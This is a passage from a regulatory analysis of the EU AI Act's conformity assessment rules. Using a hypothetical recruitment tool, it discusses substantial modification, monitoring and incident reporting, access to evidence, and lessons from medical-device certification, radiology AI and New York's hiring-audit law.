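One possible solution is to sort changes by technique. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses a proposal by Hacker and Holweg for deciding when a modification creates a new model. They treat new standing instructions, access to extra documents and minor further training as insubstantial, and heavier retraining as substantial. Developers would find such a list easy to apply, but it fits Article 3(23) badly, because the test there depends on a change's effects. A single new instruction to favour unbroken employment could make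 the recruitment company's tool much worse for people with career breaks, without any retraining.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats the question as one about identity, since under Recital 128 a substantially modified system should count as a new one. The paper describes an imaginary hospital system that prioritizes emergency patients. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules, and the hospital's engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians believe it has become substantially different and want a full re-assessment.

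Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same system as long as its function, its required qualities and its overall level on those qualities stay the same. The provider would combine measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few grades. A drop to a lower grade would make it a different system and trigger a new assessment, but small fluctuations within a grade would not.

This would make decisions more predictable, and the provider would have to publish how it weighs the measures. But Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one quality may be tolerable if the others stay high, whereas the Act requires a system to meet each requirement. Better accuracy for most applicants therefore cannot make up for unlawful treatment of a few. The proposal is also purely conceptual and has not been tried on a real product.

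The Act also has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. If a staffing agency sells the recruitment tool under its own brand with a different interface, and an authority finds bias in the agency's version, the authority has to decide whether the finding also applies to the original. Ferrario proposes comparing the two versions' intended purpose, required qualities and current measurements. If all of these match, tests and corrective measures for one version would also count for the other.

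### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in its technical documentation. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) states that changes the provider has determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

The recruitment company's plan allows a new version twice a year if no figure falls by more than two percentage points, but it does not specify which earlier version to compare with. If each release is compared only with the one before, accuracy for people with long career breaks could fall from 61% to 59%, 57%, 55% and 53% over two years without breaking the rule. The plan should require the company to compare every release with the figures in the original assessment.

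Plans are harder to write for systems whose behaviour drifts as they learn. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that both assessment procedures examine a system at one point in time, and that the Commission has not said whether a provider has "foreseen" drift if it knows the limits of the drift but not the path it will take. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The draft guidelines from May 2026 cover only classification, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on compliance would follow. Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI.

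The United States has a similar scheme for medical devices. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with the device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. If a change fails the manufacturer's own criteria, the agency's non-binding guidance recommends recording it and not implementing it. The main difference for the recruitment tool is that the company approves its own plan under internal control, whereas a public agency reviews the American plan.

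### Certificates, monitoring and incident reports

A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can extend it after a re-assessment. If the system stops complying and the provider does not correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A provider that uses internal control has no certificate, and its declaration of conformity has no expiry date, though the provider must keep it up to date. The call-centre software that infers emotions needs a fresh examination within four years if a notified body certified it. The recruitment tool, assessed only by its provider, could stay on sale for a decade without another assessment if the provider never substantially modified it.

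The evidence can become outdated even if the tool stays the same. The company trained the tool on applications from 2023 to mid-2027. If most applicants later use AI to write their CVs, a tool that learned to score fluent writing highly may no longer separate strong applicants from weak ones. This isn't a substantial modification, because the AI system hasn't changed, so only monitoring can reveal the problem.

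Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Employers using the recruitment tool have most of the useful data, such as who was interviewed and who was hired. Article 26 requires them to follow the monitoring instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider, but it doesn't list any data they must share. The company should therefore include data sharing in its sales contracts. An employer that has reason to think the tool endangers applicants' rights even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor.

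Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the recruitment tool would count. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the provider suspects that its tool discriminates, it should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and report the problem before trying repairs.

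The reporting rules suit accidents better than discrimination. People notice a death or a power cut, but a biased ranking looks like hundreds of ordinary rejections at different employers. The time limits for reporting start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and a company that never compares outcomes across groups may never become aware of one. That failure would breach its monitoring duty, but the breach could also go undiscovered.

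### When the supplier replaces the language model

Suppose the supplier retires the language model used in the recruitment tool in 2029 and offers a newer one. The tool's intended purpose stays the same, but the company's plan for future changes expressly excludes switching to a different language model. The switch is therefore a substantial modification if it affects the tool's compliance.

The new model produces every score, so it could change accuracy, bias, robustness and security. Recital 128 suggests that the system needs a new assessment, and the company would be wise to carry one out. Arguing that compliance is unaffected would save little work, because the company would first have to repeat most of the tests that a new assessment needs.

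Under internal control, the company makes this decision alone. For the call-centre software, the notified body would decide, and it could approve the change with a supplement to the existing certificate instead of requiring a new assessment.

Much of the earlier work remains useful:

| Earlier evidence | What it is worth after the change |
|---|---|
| Quality management procedures | Still valid, if staff followed them when they chose the new model |
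| Test that the tool deletes names and postcodes | Still valid, because the deletion happens before the text reaches the language model |
| Description of the 180,000 training applications | Still accurate, but the company has to train the new model on them and obtain the supplier's documentation for it |
| The 12,000 test applications | Useful for comparing the models, though a fresh sample is better for the final test |
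| Accuracy and bias results | No longer valid |
| Tests for hidden instructions and for scores that vary between runs | No longer valid |
| Trial with 24 recruiters | Valid for the layout of the screen, but not for how far recruiters trust the ranking, because the new model may write more persuasive reasons |

The company could have written a broader plan that allowed any language model meeting its accuracy limits. Such a plan might cover a minor update from the same supplier. The argument is weaker for a model that didn't exist at the time of the assessment, because Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance. A few accuracy limits don't measure weaknesses that only the new model has.

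A new version of the tool can match the old results overall and still treat many applicants differently. The old version placed 1,872 of the 2,400 applicants whom recruiters had interviewed in the top quarter, which is 78%. If the new model drops 300 of them and promotes 300 others, the figure is still 78%, but 600 people, or 25% of the group, get a different result. The two-point limit is also hard to apply to the 310 people with long career breaks, because two percentage points of that group is only about six people.

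*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how such changes affect users, who may not understand why the same input now produces a different output. A recruiter who has learned to correct for a system that wrongly marks down applications with career breaks might keep doing so after the company has fixed the fault, or might miss a new weakness. Such problems can arise even if the change needs no new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley reject telling users about every update, because users would soon stop reading the notices. They propose thresholds above which the provider must inform users. The recruitment company could, for example, notify recruiters whenever an update moves more than one applicant in ten onto or off the first page.

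The supplier might also change the model without telling anyone, and the company would then unknowingly be selling an unassessed system. Unless its contract guarantees a fixed version, the company should score the same 200 applications every night and look for sudden differences. If it finds one, it can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers that version. Otherwise, it may have to switch off the ranking for all 35 customers while it tests the new model.

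### Who can see the evidence

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | The entry in the EU database |
| Employers that use the tool | The instructions for use |
| Market surveillance authorities | The full file and data sets, and the source code if other checks are not enough |
| Equality bodies and other rights authorities | Documents they need for their work, through the market surveillance authority |
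| Rejected applicants | An explanation from the employer |

For most Annex III systems, the database entry must include the provider's name and address, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions include the declared accuracy and known limits, so anyone could read that the recruitment company tells recruiters to check applications with long career breaks themselves. A city council that uses the tool must add a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it adds nothing. Entries for police and migration systems are not public, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Article 49 does not require registration for AI in regulated products.

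If a market surveillance authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the language model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Equality bodies had a more direct right to documents under the original Act, but since the Omnibus they must ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the provider or employer if necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were violated, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. All these bodies must protect trade secrets, so the evidence they see normally stays confidential.

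An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their rights can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the employer based the decision on the tool's output and the decision significantly affected the applicant. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

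The explanation covers one decision. It might tell an applicant that the tool ranked her 140th out of 200 and that the recruiter read only the first page, but it need not include the bias tests or other applicants' scores. The employer may not know much more. The European Commission's overview of the Act says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The tool gives a short reason for each score, but a language model's stated reason may not be the real cause. The applicant would learn more by also reading the instructions in the database, where she could find that the tool has a known problem with career breaks like hers.

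Outside researchers have no right under the Act to see the technical documentation, the test data or the logs. They can read the database entry, and they can test the tool themselves if the company or an employer lets them. They can also send made-up applications to employers, but the replies won't show whether the tool or the recruiter turned someone down. Without the company's cooperation, they can't check:

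- whether the declared 78% is correct, or who was in the test set;
- how many versions failed before one passed;
- how the tool treats groups that the instructions don't mention;
- why the company considered 61% acceptable;
- whether the version that employers use today is the one the company assessed.

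## What experience with comparable checks shows

No provider has yet had to carry out a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so the nearest evidence comes from medical devices, AI software for radiology, self-certified products, and hiring tools in New York City. Researchers in these fields have mostly counted recalls, published papers and posted audits. These counts don't show at what stage of development a check found a defect.

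### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Notified bodies have certified medical devices in the EU since the 1990s. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which devices may go on sale. Many devices pass through both, so researchers can compare the two systems.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

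| Where the device first gained approval | Devices | Devices with an alert or recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 232 | 62 | 27% |
| United States | 77 | 11 | 14% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences in time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, devices that reached the EU first had 2.9 times the US group's rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide partly because only 11 devices in the US group had a problem.

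The result fits the view that the European check was weaker, but companies were not assigned to a regulator at random. A company with a less mature design may have gone to Europe first because approval was quicker there. The EU group also includes 103 devices that never gained US approval during the study. *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an article on the cardiology news site TCTMD, gives the median gap between the two approvals as one month for devices on the FDA's lighter route and 36 months for those that needed a full new application. European patients therefore got some useful devices three years earlier, but also some faulty ones.

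Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of US devices, notes that recalls depend on people reporting problems, and that problems are more likely to surface with devices that doctors use often. A device can raise serious concerns without being recalled. The amount of reporting can also change greatly over time. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that manufacturers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 to 757 a year between 2006 and 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100. Increased reporting by manufacturers is a more likely explanation for this rise than a twelvefold increase in danger from the devices.

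The comparison is little help in judging self-assessment, because notified bodies and the public agency are both outside checks. It is most relevant to the AI systems that need a notified body, such as the call-centre software that infers emotions. Even for these systems, recalls would be a poor measure of how well the checks work, because hardly anyone notices when software misreads a caller's mood.

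### The evidence behind a certificate

Researchers in the British study covered by the systematic review also tried to find out what notified bodies relied on when certifying devices. They asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical data behind their EU approval, and four manufacturers supplied them.

Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister could not get the data that notified bodies had used either, so *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (2014) relies instead on assessments that Austrian authorities had commissioned for reimbursement decisions. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main clinical trials for 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations.

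Because of these gaps, outsiders could not tell whether the notified bodies had enough evidence. Researchers who want to evaluate assessments under the AI Act will face the same obstacle unless providers or authorities cooperate.

### What the notified body checked at PIP

The best-known failure of a European certificate involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its file. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and cites a British finding that the implants ruptured twice as often as others.

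The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its design. It did so on 25 February 2004 and had a certificate by 15 March. By then PIP had been using the unapproved gel for over a year.

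Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never physically examined an implant and, on their account, never audited PIP's business records. The French judgment, however, records that auditors did check the purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009. Both accounts could be right if the auditors looked at how PIP ordered materials without adding up the quantities.

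Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant production would have exposed the fraud. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel and made about 20,000 implants. It deleted the records of its industrial gel purchases from the database but left those for the approved gel unaltered. TÜV argued in court that such a comparison is harder than it sounds, since an auditor has to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for existing stock. The French appeal court thought that a whole year without any purchases of the approved gel was obvious enough. It also found that PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so an unannounced visit would have uncovered it.

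In the end, a public agency discovered the substitution during an inspection in March 2010.

Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV breached its duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that the law then in force imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then found no breach. The French court upheld a finding of breach in 2023, but quashed other parts of the ruling, including the period of liability, and sent them back to a lower court. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it again held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

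In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), a statement on that year's judgment, TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. It adds that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. Much of the old system did rely on checking procedures rather than finished products, which is also the main criticism of it.

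PIP is a single case of deliberate deception, so it cannot show how often certificates are wrong. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that certification was not designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules. The case does show how a product can come to differ from what its file describes while every scheduled audit goes well.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose the call-centre company submits a file about software trained on calls from consenting customers, then sells a version trained on recordings it had no right to use. A notified body that reads only the file would miss the switch. Checking software can be much cheaper than cutting open implants, because an assessor can compare a digital fingerprint of the certified version with that of the version customers run. If the software runs only on the company's servers, the assessor needs access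 to those servers and also needs some assurance that the company hasn't prepared them for the visit.

### The stricter regulation of 2017

The EU replaced its old rules on medical devices with Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation made mandatory the three checks that were missing at PIP, the French breast implant manufacturer. The AI Act's Annex VII, which governs assessment by a notified body, is less demanding on all three.

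| Weakness at PIP | Medical devices since 2021 | Annex VII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| PIP knew about every visit in advance | At least one unannounced inspection every five years | Periodic audits, with no set frequency and no duty to arrive unannounced |
| Nobody examined the implants | The notified body takes samples and compares them with the design file | The notified body may test the certified system again |
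| Nobody compared gel purchases with output | The notified body checks that materials match the number of products | No equivalent duty |

Medical devices that contain AI still face the stricter inspections under device law. The only inspection rules for biometric systems outside product law are those in Annex VII, so a maker of emotion recognition software could go years without a surprise visit.

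There is limited evidence on whether the stricter regulation made devices safer. The main official source is the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, cites two figures from it: reports of serious incidents rose by 20%, while corrective actions rose by 1%. It concludes that more reporting does not automatically lead to safer products. But according to a UK government memorandum, the evaluation indicates that the regulation is strengthening safety and performance and increasing transparency.

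The two figures fit several explanations. Manufacturers may have reported minor events that they used to ignore, or they may have found real problems without correcting them. Neither figure is a rate of harm per device in use. The regulation also applied across the EU at once, so no similar group of European manufacturers stayed under the old rules throughout.

Stricter checks may also have kept products off the market. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that the number of new CE-marked AI products for radiology fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They think the likely causes were more demanding regulation and a loss of interest among investors in a crowded market. Their data cannot separate the two causes or show whether the missing products would have been good.

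### CE-marked AI for radiology

Radiology software is the closest match in technology, since many products use machine learning to find tumours, strokes or fractures in scans. It may also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, identified 100 CE-marked products and searched for peer-reviewed papers on each. They sorted the papers by a six-level scale:

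- **Levels 1 and 2:** whether the software works technically and how accurate it is on its own.
- **Level 3:** whether it improves a radiologist's diagnosis.
- **Level 4:** whether it changes treatment.
- **Level 5:** whether patients do better.
- **Level 6:** whether the benefits to society justify the costs.

Antonissen and colleagues repeated the survey for products on sale in March 2023.

| Highest level of published evidence | 100 products in 2020 | 173 products in 2023 |
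|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 18% | 35% |
| Levels 3 to 6 | 18% | 31% |

The share of products with any published evidence rose from 36% to 66%. The quality of the papers improved less. Among the 421 papers added in the follow-up, 41% used data from several hospitals or centres, up from 30% in the first survey. But only 45% were independent of the vendor, down from 49%, and only 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using old scans, down from 19%. Both declines are small enough that they could be due to chance.

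Of the 85 products that appear in both surveys, 61% had no published evidence in 2020 and 19% had none by 2023. Much of the public evidence thus arrived after the products had their CE marking. The published percentages also imply that about half of the 88 newer products had no paper in 2023.

A product with no published papers may still have been tested, because the law requires clinical evidence for certification but doesn't require manufacturers to publish it in a journal. The surveys measure what a hospital can find out before it buys, not what a notified body saw. They also count papers regardless of their results, so a product with three papers may be worse than one with none.

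Of the 100 products in the first survey, 32 were in class I, where the manufacturer certified its own product, and 53 were in class IIa, which required a notified body. Van Leeuwen and colleagues could not establish the class of the other 15. Some products with nearly the same purpose, such as detecting blocked arteries in the brain, were in different classes. Comparing the accuracy of such products would be a fair test of what a notified body adds, but they did not do this.

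On the same scale, the recruitment company's figure of 78% agreement with past recruiters is at level 2. Its trials with 24 recruiters come close to level 3, because they studied how people use the ranking. The company has no evidence at level 5, which would require showing that employers hire better people or treat applicants more fairly. Outside evidence may also be scarcer in recruitment than in radiology, where doctors routinely publish studies of the equipment they use.

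### Self-declared products and targeted inspections

Many everyday products, such as phone chargers, carry the CE marking on the manufacturer's declaration alone, as the recruitment tool will. Market surveillance authorities run campaigns in which they buy such products, test them and publish the share that fail. Authorities usually choose products they already suspect, so these failure rates tend to be higher than the rate across all products.

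An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 models of charger are on sale and 100 of them break the rules. Inspectors look for warning signs such as a very low price or a missing address. The signs are present on 60 of the 100 bad models and on 90 of the 900 good ones. If the inspectors test all 150 suspicious models, 60 fail:

60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40%

The inspectors did their job well, because they found more than half of the faulty chargers by testing 15% of the market. But the campaign's 40% failure rate does not apply to self-declared products in general, since only 10% of all models are faulty.

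Campaigns also differ in what they count as a failure. A charger with an incomplete label and one that can electrocute its owner may both be "non-compliant". Safety failures are much more useful for comparison with the AI Act, but readers can't identify them in a report that combines the two kinds.

Authorities that supervise AI could avoid the problem by choosing some systems at random. If an authority checked 50 randomly chosen recruitment tools and 5 failed, it could estimate a failure rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 21%. The estimate would be imprecise, but it would cover the whole market. The authority could use the rest of its budget to follow up complaints and other warning signs, and publish the two sets of results separately.

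### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers the same kind of product as the hypothetical recruitment tool. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The auditor compares selection rates across groups, as the recruitment company did in its own bias test.

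The law is stricter than the AI Act's internal control in requiring an outside auditor and public results. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. The law also lets employers decide whether it covers them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

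Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. An employer that decides its tool has less influence than that need not post anything. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer apart from one that ignores the law or uses no tool at all. The researchers called this "null compliance".

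Nearly all the published audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have concluded that the law didn't cover them, which would make the published audits unrepresentative.

The AI Act partly closes this gap. A provider that claims an exemption for an Annex III system must still register it, so authorities at least know where to look. But a provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it, so some of the non-disclosure seen in New York could recur.

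The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city's consumer protection department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, summarises the findings:

- The department reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
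- The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it.
- Its staff did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

The 17 problems are only potential, and the comptroller did not test whether any tool discriminated. Still, two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different results. The same could happen under the AI Act, whose authorities will have far longer files to read and will also depend partly on complaints. An inspector who checks only that a bias test exists will pass the recruitment company's file even if the test included too few applicants.

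New York's Local Law 144 provides less evidence about how tools are developed. An employer can buy a finished tool and commission the audit afterwards, and the published summary reports selection rates but not how the tool was developed. Even if the law were perfectly enforced, the audits would not show whether developers had begun testing earlier.

### Voluntary trials of the AI Act

Rehearsals of the AI Act's own procedure, which should be the most relevant evidence, have so far produced few figures. Spain did not publish the number of defects found in the 11 systems that completed its sandbox, and the Scania case study gave no performance results. Neither account records the stage at which any defect was found or the cost of finding and correcting it.

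Companies have little reason to publish data on the defects they find. A provider that pays a test laboratory for a trial assessment would be revealing its own failures, and the laboratory would be revealing a customer's. A sandbox authority could more easily publish such data, because it could combine the figures without naming participants. It would need to record only four things for each defect: the requirement concerned, the date the defect was found, the stage of development, and the hours spent correcting it.

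### A study that would measure earlier discovery

To show convincingly whether an assessment leads people to find defects earlier, a study needs a known set of defects and groups that differ only in the assessment they expect. Counting the defects found is not enough, because a company that lists many in its first month may have looked carefully or may have started with worse data.

One way to arrange this is an experiment in which paid teams build the same kind of product:

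1. Researchers give every team the same specification for a tool that ranks applicants, along with a set of invented applications.
2. They plant five faults in the materials. Some applications might appear in both the training and test sets, for example, and applicants with career breaks might be almost absent.
3. They assign teams at random to one of three groups. The first expects no assessment. The second knows from the start that it must pass one at the end. The third expects the same final assessment and also has an outsider review its labels, data and test plan before training.
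4. Each team works in a system that automatically dates every test, change and recorded fault.
5. Examiners who don't know which group a team belongs to inspect all the finished tools for planted and unplanned faults.
6. The researchers add up the hours that teams and reviewers spend, including any retraining.

The main outcome would be the share of planted faults found before the first training run. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of expecting an assessment, and comparing the second and third would show what an early outside review adds. The final inspection would show whether teams had found easy faults sooner but still released equally bad tools.

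The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose teams normally find 40% of the faults before training, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faults needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

A careful team tends to find several faults, so five faults in one team provide less information than five independent observations. If the correlation between faults in the same team is 0.3, the number of faults required in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, to about 207. At five faults per team, that means 42 teams in each group and 126 in all, more than eleven times as many as completed Spain's sandbox.

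Paid teams with invented data have no investors, customers or launch date, so they may correct faults more readily than a real company would. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults nobody anticipated. The experiment should therefore run alongside a study of real providers.

The AI Act offers a chance for one, because the duties for Annex III systems begin eight months before those for AI in products. Researchers could collect the date of each provider's first bias or safety test and compare how it shifts in the two groups. If makers of Annex III systems moved that test from 3 weeks before release to 12, while makers of AI in products moved it from 5 weeks to 7, the estimated effect would be 7 weeks:

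(12 − 3) − (7 − 5) = 7

The estimate would be rough, because product makers will also prepare before their own deadline, which would make the effect look smaller, and many of them must already follow other safety rules. It would also depend on accurate dates, which researchers should take from version control systems rather than from documents written for the assessment.

Both comparisons need records from before the duties begin. A company that kept no dated log of its early tests cannot reliably reconstruct one later, so researchers would have to reach agreements with providers early in 2027 and start collecting test dates at once.
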